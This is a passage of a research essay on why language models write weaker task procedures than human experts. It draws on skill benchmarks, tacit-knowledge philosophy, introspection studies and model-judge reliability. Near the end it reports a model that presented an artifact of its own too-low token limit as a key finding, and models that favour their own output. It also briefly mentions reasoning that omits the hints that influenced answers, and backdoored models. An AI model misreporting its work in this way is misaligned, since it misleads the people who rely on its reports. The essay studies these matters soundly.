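| Anthropic's skill creator | 40.6% |
| OpenAI's skill creator | 42.2% |
| OpenSkill, another method that searches the web | 46.0% |
| MUSE-Autoskill | 47.2% |
| Expert-written | 54.4% |
| SkillAlchemy | 55.8% |

SkillAlchemy gained 19.9 points over no skill, 1.4 more than the experts' skills did. That difference could easily be due to chance, and Wang and colleagues don't claim to have beaten the experts. Still, this is by far the best result so far for model-written skills that did not depend on graded attempts.

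Some of SkillAlchemy's skills contain information that a model would probably not produce unaided. One SkillsBench task requires an agent to calibrate a simulation of Lake Mendota in Wisconsin until the simulated water temperatures match measurements. SkillAlchemy found in the simulator's source code that the program numbers its water layers from the bottom up. An agent that treats the first layer as the surface gets plausible temperatures but a wrong error score, and the program gives no warning. The program can also report success when it has produced no output.

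The comparison with experts is not quite even. SkillAlchemy was given the task description and wrote for that task, so its lake skill names the lake, the dates, the folders and the target accuracy. Experts had to leave these details out, although their calibration guide for the lake gives an error below 2°C, the benchmark's pass mark, as the general definition of a good calibration. Wang and colleagues kept the verifiers, reference solutions and experts' skills from the writing model and excluded pages about SkillsBench from its searches, but the model could still find published calibrations of the same lake.

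The experts kept a clear lead in one field, media production, where their skills averaged 68% and SkillAlchemy's averaged 56%. The generated skills described the overall procedure correctly but often lacked the specific steps and tuned parameter values for the stages where attempts tend to fail. A search can't find those values if nobody has published them. The field had only five tasks, so this comparison is weak evidence at best.

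### Knowledge or the right questions?

In the table, the two official tools gained only 5 to 6 points, although they could search the same web as SkillAlchemy. Most of SkillAlchemy's advantage therefore comes from how it decides what to look for and what to keep, so its success doesn't clearly show that models lack content.

One example is a task in which the agent has to add formulas to a spreadsheet to calculate trade statistics for six Gulf countries. OpenSkill's searches found that the program doing the calculation might not support a formula, or that the saved file might contain outdated values. But its skill didn't include a step to check the finished file for these faults, and all five attempts failed. SkillAlchemy's skill included steps to recalculate the file, reopen it and check the values, and all five attempts passed.

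Nothing in that check is obscure. A model asked "what can go wrong when a program writes formulas into a spreadsheet?" could probably have listed the same risks from memory. Wang and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time, and each removal lowered the score by 5.0 to 15.7 points in the three fields they tested, but they never tested the method without the web. If the same three stages worked nearly as well from the model's memory, that would show that the models already had the knowledge and only needed to be asked the right questions.

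### A model may know what it does not write

Ten skills written from a one-sentence topic show what a model includes in about a thousand words, not everything it has learned about the topic. This is the main objection to the content explanation, and it applies equally to the rewriting study. Guo and colleagues define items outside the prior as content that the model rarely writes on its own, but their conclusion that an expert's value lies in "knowledge outside the model's prior" is easy to misread as a claim about what the model hasn't learned. In the flood task, for example, agents without the skill rarely used the Log-Pearson distribution, although the models' training data very probably covered it.

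Research on factual recall strengthens the objection. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the original text leading up to it, either alone or with a question attached. They counted it as known only if the model also answered four separate questions about it, two of them in the reverse direction. For example, a model may be able to say where the band Oasis played its first gig but fail to name the band that played its first gig at that club.

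The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning first. Reasoning let models recall 40% to 65% of the stored facts that they could not recall directly. Reverse questions were harder to answer, but the models recognised the answer just as often when it appeared in a list of options.

Writing a skill resembles the reverse question. A model asked about the Log-Pearson distribution can say that hydrologists use it for floods, but to write the skill, it has to start from floods and recall the distribution. The parallel is limited because Wikipedia is unusually well represented in training data, while many items in a skill concern the quirks of one program or dataset. Models have therefore probably stored a smaller share of those items than of the facts in Wikipedia. Skills also contain items that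 no model could have stored, such as the name of a script in the same folder.

One result in the rewriting study does suggest that models lack some of the knowledge. The two GPT models could search the web in the main experiment, both when they rewrote skills and when they wrote their own. Without search, GPT-5.6-Luna's own skills were further from the experts', and its rewritten skills lost 7.0 points on MedCalc-Bench instead of 4.3. It apparently found things online that it did not produce from memory. This shows that missing knowledge plays a part, but one model on one benchmark is too little evidence to tell how large a part.

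### An experiment to separate the two

Guo and colleagues already have the ideal material for a direct test, a list of items that experts wrote and models left out. The first step would be to discard headings and anything specific to the task's own files. The models would then face questions about each remaining item that give away more and more of the answer, without web access. For the flood skill, they might look like this:

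| Test | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Open question | Sixty years of yearly peak flows from a USGS station: how should one estimate the 100-year flood? |
| Pointed question | Which probability distribution does the USGS fit to yearly peak flows? |
| Completion | The expert's skill up to the words that name the distribution |
| Recognition | Four distributions to choose from, including the right one |

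As far as its behaviour shows, a model that fails all four tests lacks the knowledge. If it passes the open question, it could recall the knowledge without help but left it out of the skill. If it passes only the later tests, it has stored the knowledge but needs help to recall it.

A question can also give away part of its answer, so a model might pass by guessing well from the hint. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, where they gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer to a factual question. The hint corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers longer than one token. To check that the models were recognising something and not just exploiting the hint, they compared correct first tokens with false ones that fitted the same type of answer and had seemed equally likely to the model. The models continued the correct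 ones with more confidence. An experiment on skills could likewise ask about a false but plausible version of each item, since a model that accepts the true and false versions equally often doesn't know the item.

Knowing what a model can answer would still leave open whether this explains the weak skills. In a second step, the model would therefore write each skill again under four conditions:

1. It gets only the topic, as before.
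2. It also gets the open questions about the omitted items, without answers.
3. It gets the same number of open questions about items that it already includes.
4. It gets the questions about the omitted items together with documents that answer them.

A solver would then attempt the tasks with each version and with the expert's skill. The third condition controls for the possibility that any list of questions might make a model write more carefully. If the second condition closes most of the gap to the expert and the third doesn't, models mainly fail to think of what matters. If only the fourth closes the gap, they mainly lack the knowledge. If the gap remains even in the fourth, the expert's skill is better for some other reason, perhaps how it selects and orders its advice.

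Nobody has published an experiment that tests whether models lack the knowledge experts write down or only need prompting to write it. The answer would show what help models need from people. If they lack the knowledge, it has to come from an expert or a document, item by item. If they only need prompting, an expert could write a page of questions for a whole field and let the model write the skills.

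## Do models know how to do things they cannot describe?

A good question helps a model write down only what it can put into words, and it may have know-how that it cannot express. Philosophers and psychologists call such know-how tacit knowledge. Most cyclists, for example, cannot explain how they keep their balance. If models also have tacit knowledge, they perform tasks better than they explain them, and anyone who works from their explanations, including the same model in a new session, gets only part of the skill. There is good evidence for tacit knowledge in human experts, but it explains less about model-written procedures than one might expect, because expert skills help most on tasks that models can hardly do by themselves.

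### Rules and the ability to apply them

In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1945) argued against the view that people act intelligently by first consulting a rule and then following it. Consulting a rule is itself something a person can do well or badly. If doing it well required consulting another rule, consulting that rule well would require yet another, and nobody could ever begin.

Ryle's best-known example is a strong chess player who teaches a weak one every maxim he can think of. The weak player learns them by heart and still plays badly, because he doesn't see which maxim fits the position or how to use it. A further maxim about when to use the others wouldn't help, because he could misapply that one too. Ryle thought that stated rules come after skilled practice. Logicians, for example, found the rules of inference by studying arguments that people could already make.

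Ryle accepts that we can always, in principle, state why a skilled person tends to succeed. His argument is about the person who reads the rule, so it bears on why models use procedures well. The agents in the flood task had the opposite problem from the weak chess player. They knew how to apply the maxim, since most attempts passed once a skill named the right distribution, but they rarely came up with it themselves.

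### Is knowing how a kind of knowing that?

In 2001 the philosophers Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On their view, a person knows how to swim if there is some way of moving that they know is a way for them to swim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out their answer to Ryle's regress, which is that it never starts, because people use much of what they know without a separate act of consulting it. Someone leaving a room uses the knowledge that turning the knob and pushing opens the door, without first putting that thought to themselves.

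An obvious objection is that a learner can know the fact without having the skill. An instructor points at a swimmer and correctly says, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The learner believes this but still can't swim. Stanley and Williamson answer that knowing how to swim requires knowing the method under a "practical mode of presentation", a way of thinking about it that guides action. Critics call this notion obscure or suspect that it is know-how under another name.

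Carlotta Pavese has since offered a more concrete version, modelled on computer programs. A program breaks a task into the smallest operations that a particular system can execute, so a system that represents a task this way can also perform it. The same instructions can therefore be know-how for one system but not for another. For example, the instruction "calibrate the simulation" in a skill file may be enough for an agent that can already write a calibration routine, but useless to one that cannot.

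The dispute over whether all know-how is knowledge of facts matters less for model-written procedures than its prominence suggests. Even if all know-how is factual, a performer may be able to express some of those facts only by doing the thing or pointing at it. So on either view, whether a model can do things it cannot describe is an empirical question.

### Bicycles, faces and lasers

The claim that some knowledge resists description comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell". In *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962), he explained it in terms of attention. A batsman relies on the feel of the bat while attending to the ball, and will miss if he looks at the bat instead. Someone who recognises a face likewise relies on hundreds of features without attending to any of them. The British police kept slides of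 550 facial characteristics from which witnesses could assemble a likeness, and the likeness was only one clue among others.

Polanyi also cites an experiment in which subjects saw nonsense syllables, some of which preceded an electric shock. The subjects came to anticipate the shocks, but when asked which syllables came before them, they named the wrong ones.

He considers the objection that an observer could film a cyclist and work out what the muscles do. He replies that the cyclist could already ride before being filmed but couldn't have told anyone how. A learner given a list of the movements would also still have to find the knack of combining them. His claim is about what a performer can say unaided, so someone who studies a recording may still discover more.

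The sociologist Harry Collins looked for tacit knowledge in laboratories. In 1971 he visited seven British groups that had built or were building a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the laser the year before. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) reports that nobody he spoke to had built a working one from written sources alone, though several had tried. They succeeded after visiting and telephoning a laboratory that had one, or after someone moved from one laboratory to another.

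Even the source laboratories did not fully understand their own devices. One supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes needed very precise machining, which another group found impossible. Yet a British laboratory that filed the shapes roughly from templates and an American one that used lengths of aluminium banister rail both built working lasers.

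This evidence for knowledge that cannot be put into words is weaker than its reputation suggests. Scientists deliberately left some of the knowledge out of their articles. One told Collins that he always told the truth, "but not the whole truth". Other details were missing because nobody had realised they mattered. The Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* gives the best example. People who worked from a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead to the top electrode too long. Its inductance was then too high, and the laser would not fire. Visitors to a working laboratory saw a metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

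"Keep this lead short" is easy to write once someone knows that the length matters, and knowing such details makes an expert's skill valuable. Even details this easy to write down can cause long delays when they are left out. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes Russian measurements of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire. Western groups repeated them only in 1999, some twenty years later, and Collins attributes at least part of the delay to tacit knowledge. He also holds that all knowledge includes some rules that may be impossible to state even in principle, such as those for using x in algebra, but the laser study doesn't show this.

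### How much experts leave out

Cognitive task analysis can measure omissions. In a structured interview, an analyst asks an expert about each step and choice in a task, then turns the answers into a checklist. Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three surgeons teaching a colonoscopy to junior doctors. They told the surgeons to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. After interviewing the surgeons, they compared a checklist of 26 steps and a second list of decisions with what each surgeon had said while teaching.

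| Surgeon | Steps mentioned | Steps explained (how to do them) | Decisions described |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 50% | 26% | 38% |

All three surgeons were known in their department as outstanding teachers. Sullivan and colleagues conclude that practice had made the steps automatic, so the surgeons could no longer consciously access them. Some of the omissions may have a simpler explanation. The checklist includes obtaining consent and making sure the equipment works, which a surgeon may not mention because they are obvious. The study was small, with one analyst and no independent standard for what a complete description contains.

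A later paper, *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), found larger gaps when three experts taught cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens the airway through the neck. On average, they omitted 51% of the actions, 71% of the relevant clinical knowledge and 73% of the decisions. They explained how to perform only 13% of the actions. In interviews afterwards, they described 44% of the 46 steps unprompted and 66% after the analyst questioned them.

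When questioned, the experts described about ten more steps each, so they were able to put those steps into words. They still left out about a third of the list. Some of the missing steps may be ones a surgeon takes but can't describe, and some may be steps that only other surgeons take, since the study also interviewed three additional surgeons.

These findings also complicate the tacit-knowledge explanation, because if human experts leave out half of what they do, it is unclear why their written skills work so well. One likely reason is that the people who wrote the SkillsBench skills had time to write, revise and test them, while the surgeons were talking during an operation. Another is that an agent that writes competent code can fill many of the gaps in an expert's instructions, whereas a junior doctor cannot fill the gaps in a surgeon's account. Tacit knowledge would explain the asymmetry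 only if models left out more than experts do, or left out things the agent can't supply for itself.

### The bottleneck in expert systems

Computer scientists met the same problem when they built expert systems in the 1970s and 1980s. These programs imitated a specialist's judgement with hundreds of if-then rules, which engineers obtained by interviewing the specialist. The interviews were slow, and Edward Feigenbaum, one of the field's founders, called knowledge acquisition its bottleneck. Interviewing has not become much faster since. Sullivan and colleagues put the effort at 30 to 35 hours for each hour of expertise.

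*Learning by Being Told and Learning from Examples* (Michalski and Chilausky, 1980) compared two sets of rules for diagnosing 15 soybean diseases. A plant pathologist stated one set, and a program derived the other from 290 diagnosed plants. On 340 other plants, the pathologist's rules ranked the correct disease first in 71.8% of cases, compared with 97.6% for the program's rules.

This result is consistent with the specialist being better at diagnosing than at explaining. But the program also had the correct answer for every plant, and nobody checked the specialist's rules against those answers. The comparison therefore cannot separate the benefit of studying performance from the benefit of feedback. The same problem arises with language models.

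### Explanations that come from theories

People also give fluent but wrong accounts of their own thinking. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed experiments in which experimenters changed people's behaviour and also asked them about it. In one, subjects wrote an essay against their own opinion, which then shifted. When the experimenters asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion. In another, people who had accepted a second round of electric shocks for a poor reason reacted less to the shocks than people who had a good reason, but did not rate them as significantly less painful.

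Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people usually explain their own behaviour by applying a theory of what would plausibly cause it, rather than by looking inward. Much of this theory is shared with everyone else. The explanations are accurate when the plausible cause happens to be the real one. Most of the experiments behind this conclusion concern attitudes and feelings, so they are weaker evidence on whether an expert can list the steps of a task.

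Models have read a great many human explanations, so the idea predicts that a model will describe its method correctly when it uses the textbook method and wrongly when it does not.

### What models report about themselves

Arithmetic is one example. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traced the internal features that led to Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer when it added 36 and 59. It found two pathways working in parallel. One estimated the rough size of the sum, and the other determined that the sum ends in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. If the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97, only 95 fits both. When asked how it got the answer, Claude instead described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

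Claude's description of its method is false, but anyone who follows it will get the right answer, and the method Claude really used would be awkward to follow on paper. A model can therefore misdescribe its own processing and still write good instructions, if its training data contain a good method. The misdescription is a problem only where the model's own method is better than the published one.

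Other experiments found gaps between what models report and what causes their answers. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) asked 21 open models for judgements about language and compared their answers with the probabilities they assigned to the same text. It found no evidence that a model's answers matched its own probabilities better than they matched a very similar model's.

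Other evidence suggests that models can describe some of what they have learned to do. Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me About Yourself*, trained models on examples of a behaviour without naming it. A model that had learned to pick risky gambles then described its attitude to risk as bold, and one that had learned to write insecure code reported that its code was insecure. Plunkett and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between options such as flats, using randomly generated weights for features like quiet and natural light. The models could report those weights fairly accurately. Training them to make such reports improved their accuracy, including on choices outside that training.

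Models seem able to access their internal states directly, but not reliably. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a Claude model and asked whether it noticed anything. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials.

The positive results mostly concern traits that can be described with a word or a short list of weights. A procedure is harder to describe because the description has to state which action to take under which condition. The closest case in the work of Betley and colleagues is a model with a backdoor, which behaves differently when a hidden trigger appears in its prompt. Such models could sometimes tell that they had a backdoor, but by default they could not state the trigger. Since the trigger is the condition in a rule, this hints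 that models may also struggle to describe procedures they follow. However, all these models are at least a year old, and none of the experiments tested whether another agent could use a model's description of its own method.

### Tasks with no skill to describe

Tacit knowledge can explain a poor description only if the author has the skill. On many of the tasks where expert-written procedures help most, models lack that skill. For example, an agent that passes the flood task once in 54 attempts can't reliably do the task, unlike a cyclist who can ride but can't explain how to balance.

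The explanation is more plausible when a model performs well but leaves steps out of its instructions. Lan and colleagues observed a strong agent that checked its input without being told. Such an agent might well leave that step out of a skill it wrote, as the surgeons left out steps they performed without thinking. The omission would hurt a weaker solver, but a solver of the same strength would take the step anyway. The poor results of models that wrote skills for themselves are therefore hard to explain in this way.

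Unlike a cyclist, an agent can also leave a complete record of its actions, because it acts by issuing commands and its harness can save every one. The record may not show why the model chose one command over another. For many tasks, though, a reader doesn't need the reason if the written procedure includes the right commands and the conditions for using them.

### Writing from recall or from a successful run

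The tacit-knowledge explanation predicts that a model will write better procedures from a record of its own successful run than from memory, because the record shows what the model did, including steps it might otherwise leave out. This prediction applies only to tasks the model can already do.

The experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which agents turned successful attempts into skills, fits this. The average gains look modest because they cover all 75 tasks, while the agents had skills for only about 45. If the scores on the rest stayed the same, the gains on the tasks with skills were larger:

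Codex: 2.7 × 75/45 = 4.5 points

MUSE-Autoskill: 6.5 × 75/45 = 10.8 points

On the same tasks and under the same assumption, the expert's skills added about 5.3 points in Codex and 6.8 in MUSE-Autoskill. So when the models could do the task and wrote skills from a record of success, the expert's skills had little or no advantage over theirs. In the first SkillsBench test, where models wrote skills before attempting the task, they gained nothing on average.

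That contrast comes from separate experiments with different models, harnesses and tasks. Lin and colleagues also tested each skill on the task it came from, which may overstate the gain.

Even a fair comparison would leave two explanations other than tacit know-how. First, a run's record contains new information that the model could not have recalled, such as an error message or the layout of a file. Second, choosing only successful runs tells the model writing the skill that the method worked. SkillLearnBench comes close to removing this second advantage, because with self feedback the model was given a record of its attempt but no grade. The resulting skills did hardly better than skills written in one pass, but the agent seldom passed these tasks unaided, so many of the records probably contained no know-how to extract.

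A better test would use tasks that a model passes most of the time, with several versions of each. The same model would write four skills: one from memory, one from a run it is told passed, one from a run with no grade attached, and one from only the facts found in the run, such as file names and error messages, without the sequence of actions. Another session would then use each skill to attempt versions that no author had seen. Tacit knowledge would be the best explanation if the ungraded run helped almost as much as the graded one and clearly more than the facts alone. If the facts alone helped as much as the runs, the author had only lacked information about the environment. If only the graded run helped, the benefit came from the grade.

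The possible benefit is limited either way, because even the expert's skills added only about 5 points on the tasks that Codex could already do.

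## Can a model judge its own procedures?

Model judges can often rank finished procedures, but they are bad at predicting whether a particular change will help, and they are least reliable on tasks they cannot do themselves. This partly supports the idea that models write poor procedures because they cannot tell a useful procedure from one that only reads well. A model that recognised the weaknesses in its drafts could still end up with a good procedure by writing several and keeping the best, or by revising one until it found nothing wrong.

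### From self-criticism to judging skills

In *Self-Refine* (Madaan and colleagues, 2023), a model wrote an answer, criticised it and revised it without outside help. The revisions improved many kinds of output, such as dialogue replies, but hardly helped with mathematics problems. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Jie Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that models often failed to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes made it worse. The two findings are compatible if self-criticism works mainly when the fault is easy to notice in the text, as in a dull reply, since a wrong step in a calculation can look as plausible as a right one.

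Later research moved from single answers to reusable instructions. When Guo and colleagues told models to find and fix problems in experts' skills, the pass rate fell, starting with the first rewrite. Other researchers also showed the model what the instructions produced. SPO, a 2025 method for improving prompts, has a model judge compare the outputs of two prompts and keeps the prompt whose output the judge prefers. *Self-Supervised Skill Optimization* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends this to skills and to complete agent runs. Work from 2026 also measures how closely a judge's verdicts match real results.

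### Clear, correct and useful

A clear instruction may be incorrect, and a correct one may not be useful. The invented freezer skill includes an instruction to delete every reading of -99.9. The instruction is clear, but a reader can't tell from the text whether it is correct, because that depends on the sensor. Its usefulness also depends on the solver, since an agent that would have spotted the impossible temperature anyway gains nothing. To judge usefulness, a model has to predict what a solver would do with and without the instruction.

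Clarity is the easiest of these to judge, but it is a poor guide to the other two. In SkillLearnBench, a judge rated a small model's skills almost as executable as human ones that worked far better. Gautam, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2026), in *SkillAxe*, describe a more careful system that has a similar weakness. A model splits a skill into rules and estimates three numbers for each rule after a run:

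- g, how specific and testable the rule is
- a, how closely the agent followed it
- f, how much of any failure to follow it is the skill's fault

The score for one rule is then

g · [a + (1 − a)(1 − f)]

Suppose a skill specifies the yellow with code FFFF00 and the agent uses another shade. The rule was precise, so the agent is at fault (g = 1, a = 0.3, f = 0), and the rule scores 1. If the skill had specified only "yellow", the estimates might be g = 0.2, a = 0.7 and f = 0.3, for a score of 0.18. SkillAxe would make the second rule more precise and leave the first unchanged.

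This is a good way to find vague instructions, but the formula doesn't measure whether a rule is true. The false rule about millimetres in the 3D-scan skill was specific, and the solvers followed it exactly, so it would get full marks. Gautam and colleagues acknowledge that a skill can teach a fundamentally wrong strategy without breaking any of its own rules. SkillAxe also compares results with and without the skill, but a model judges those results too.

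### Ranking skills by reading them

*Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (Piao, Wang and Chen, 2026) tested whether a judge's opinion of a skill's text matches the skill's measured benefit. Each of six benchmarks had six skills from existing methods and a seventh text from the paper's own method, which learns a general guide and uses it to write a new skill for every task. After all the runs finished, GPT-5.6-Sol scored each text without seeing any results. The most heavily weighted criterion, at 30%, was whether the text describes a reusable procedure or hard-codes the details of particular tasks. Clarity and brevity counted for 10%.

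Seven texts make 21 pairs per benchmark, or 126 in all. In 108 of them (86%), the text with the higher judge score also had the higher test score. Ten of the other 18 pairs were ties on the test.

The judge's agreement with the tests varied widely by benchmark. The published scores imply that on five of the benchmarks the judge agreed with the tests on 95 of the 96 pairs that did not tie. On SpreadsheetBench, a test of spreadsheet editing, it agreed on 13 of 20, and six of those 13 involve Piao and colleagues' own guide, which came first by both measures. On the other 14 pairs, which compare ordinary skills with each other, it agreed on seven, no better than chance.

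The near-perfect result on the other five is hard to trust fully. On HealthBench, for example, two of the skills scored 29.7% and 30.1% on 40 medical questions, and another 40 questions could easily have reversed their order. Even a judge that knew each skill's true quality should sometimes disagree with such a test. The experiment also doesn't show how well a model ranks its own skills, because GPT-5.6-Sol judged skills that Qwen3-Coder wrote.

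The judge did much worse on single edits. Piao and colleagues had it estimate how likely each of 45 proposed edits was to fix a task and how likely it was to break one. They combined these estimates into a predicted benefit and compared it with the change in test score. The rank correlation was 0.39 for the 21 edits to spreadsheet skills, which could be due to chance, and about zero for the 24 edits to scientific programming skills. In one run, the judge called two edits harmful. One added general checks on output files and raised the test score by 10 points. The other changed "create a summary file when required" to "always create one" and lowered the score by 5 points.

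Part of the problem is that an edit usually has a small effect, and the tests were too short to measure small effects well. On SpreadsheetBench, a single task changes the score by 2.5 points. But a model that revises its own skill has to judge these small effects, one edit at a time.

Better ranking would also leave much of the gap between models and experts. A perfect judge could pick the best of a model's drafts, but it could not add items that the expert includes and every draft omits.

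### Comparing runs instead of texts

A judge has more evidence if it can see what an agent did with a skill. Gautam and colleagues used SkillAxe to revise model-written skills once, then had Claude Opus 4.5 attempt 77 SkillsBench tasks twice in each condition. They graded the results with the benchmark's verifiers and with GPT-5.4, which saw the finished files but not the verifiers' tests.

| Measure | No skill | Model-written | Revised with SkillAxe | Expert-written |
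|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, verifier | 26.7% | 32.5% | 41.6% | 51.9% |
| Pass rate, model grader | 42.7% | 39.0% | 54.5% | 62.3% |
| Mean verifier score | 24.9% | 25.8% | 27.3% | 46.0% |
| Tasks with gradable output | 46.7% | 49.4% | 72.7% | 68.8% |

The revision closed 47% to 67% of the gap between the original model-written skills and the experts' as measured by the two pass rates, but it raised the mean score by only 1.5 points, about 7% of the gap and well within the margin of error. A mean score can fall below the pass rate only if some passes earned less than full marks, so the pass rates probably overstate how well the method works.

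The two graders also give opposite results on whether the unrevised skills helped. With the skills, the pass rate rises by 5.8 points under the verifier and falls by 3.7 points under the model grader. Gautam and colleagues argue that the verifiers reject valid solutions, and some may. Even so, anyone who had only the model grader's results would have concluded that the skills made performance worse.

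The last row of the table suggests that the revision mainly helped agents finish tasks. Agents with revised skills finished far more tasks, but the verifier passed only 57% of their finished work, compared with 66% with the unrevised skills. The extra tasks may have been harder. A judge can also find faults that keep an agent from finishing, such as a crash or a missing file, without knowing the right answer.

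In a second test, revising the skills made no difference to accuracy. A spreadsheet agent passed 16% of 50 new tasks without skills, and 52% with either 69 unrevised model-written skills or 22 revised ones. The agent opened an unrevised skill in only 20% of its queries, so it is hard to credit the whole 36-point gain to the text of those skills.

Peng and colleagues have stronger results. Their method runs the current skill and three alternatives on the same tasks, with no correct answers available. GPT-5.5 picks the better run in each pair. A separate step lists how the runs differ without seeing these verdicts, so they can't bias the list. Each verdict is worth one point, split among the differences. If the better run differs in checking its units and in reopening its file, each habit gets half a point. The method writes the best-supported habits into a new skill. It keeps the new skill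 only if, on other tasks, the judge prefers the new skill's runs more often than the old skill's.

The table gives average scores on six benchmarks that do have correct answers. SkillOpt, in the last column, uses those answers to improve its skills.

| Solver | No skill | Expert-written | Peng and colleagues | SkillOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58.8% | 73.7% | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 48.9% | 56.1% | 65.5% | 64.3% |
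| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.6% | 40.0% | 52.8% | 57.9% |

This is the best evidence that models can improve procedures using their own judgement. It also shows that much of the benefit does not depend on choosing well which edits to accept. On three benchmarks with GPT-5.4-mini, the full method gained 20.2 points over using no skill, and a version that accepted every new skill still gained 17.3.

Some of the improvement may again come from fixing faults that are easy to see. Without a skill, GPT-5.4-mini scored 14.7% on a multiple-choice mathematics test, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Many of its answers were probably missing or in the wrong form, which a judge can detect without doing the mathematics. Peng and colleagues report that responses written with their skills beat those written without a skill in 62.4% of comparisons on open-ended dialogue, but a model judged those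 comparisons, so they show only a model's preference. Neither they nor Gautam and colleagues report how often their judge's verdicts matched the correct answers.

### Judging a result without being able to produce it

A judge without the correct answer has to get its standard from somewhere. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, assume that it solves the problem itself and approves any answer that matches its own. Let c be the share of problems the judge solves, and k the number of possible answers. The judge then approves a right answer with probability c. When it is wrong, its own answer is equally likely to be any of the k − 1 wrong ones, so it approves a particular wrong answer with probability (1 − c)/(k − 1). The chance that it scores a right answer above a wrong one, counting ties as half, is

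AUC = ½ [1 + c − (1 − c)/(k − 1)]

Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. With four options, a judge that solves 70% of the problems reaches 0.8, and one that solves 25% reaches 0.5.

Chen and colleagues treat this as an upper limit and tested it on answers from real attempts to improve skills. Claude Sonnet solved 26.7% of the five-option research mathematics problems, which gives a limit of 0.54, and it scored 0.49 as a judge. It solved 56.7% of the factual questions, which gives a limit of 0.78, and scored 0.74. Four judges from other companies also scored close to chance or below it on the mathematics, and did better on the factual questions.

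The one exception to this limit was Claude Haiku on graduate science questions, but Chen and colleagues could not rule out a known distortion in that result. A judge can appear accurate by giving high marks to easy questions, because agents answer those correctly more often. This distortion had raised Sonnet's apparent score on the factual questions to 0.86, until they compared only answers to the same question.

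Published accuracy can also overstate a judge's ability. Sonnet scored 84% on the science questions it finished, but 62.6% if unfinished questions count as wrong. It scored 54.7% on similar questions that it was less likely to have seen in training.

If this account is right, a judge is least reliable on the tasks where expert skills help most. A model that almost never passes the flood task has little basis for telling a correct list of stations from an incorrect one. But some results are much easier to check than to produce. A judge can reopen a spreadsheet or test a unit without solving the whole task. Chen and colleagues exclude such cases from their formula.

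They also let judges decide which edits to keep, in a small trial with two or three runs per condition.

| Task | Who accepts edits | Final score | Bad edits accepted | Good edits rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Verifier | 90.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Factual questions | Judge better than chance | 82.5% | 0% | 44% |
| Factual questions | Judge not clearly better than chance | 84.2% | 33% | 33% |
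| Factual questions | Random choice | 87.5% | 33% | 50% |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 36.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Mathematics | Judge not clearly better than chance | 23.8% | 50% | 50% |
| Mathematics | Random choice | 35.0% | 25% | 25% |

The better judge accepted no harmful edits, but it rejected so many good ones that the final skill scored no higher than when edits were chosen at random. The trial is too small to rank the methods on factual questions. On mathematics, the judge did worse than random choice in every run.

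### Do models prefer their own work?

A model is at a disadvantage when judging its own work because it may repeat its mistakes. Chen and colleagues' formula becomes ½(1 + c − ρ), where ρ is the chance that the judge reaches the same wrong answer as the author. With four options and c = 0.6, independent mistakes give ρ = 0.13 and an AUC of 0.73. If the judge repeats the author's mistakes 70% of the time, the AUC falls to 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes, but the six models that Guo and colleagues tested mostly left out the same things.

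Models also seem to favour their own work over better alternatives. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a November trial in which the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. None met the standard the group expects of its employees. The models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. A model with that preference would tend to replace an expert's procedure with its own, even if it could see both.

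A model can miss a fault in its own method. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an example from the group's previous round. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do.

These observations come from one organisation and a small set of tasks, 11 in the earlier round. People have a similar bias. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated research ideas from models and favoured those that resembled their own. Self-preference alone therefore can't explain why experts write better procedures than models. Experts may have more chances to find out that a favourite method fails.

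### When is a judge worth having?

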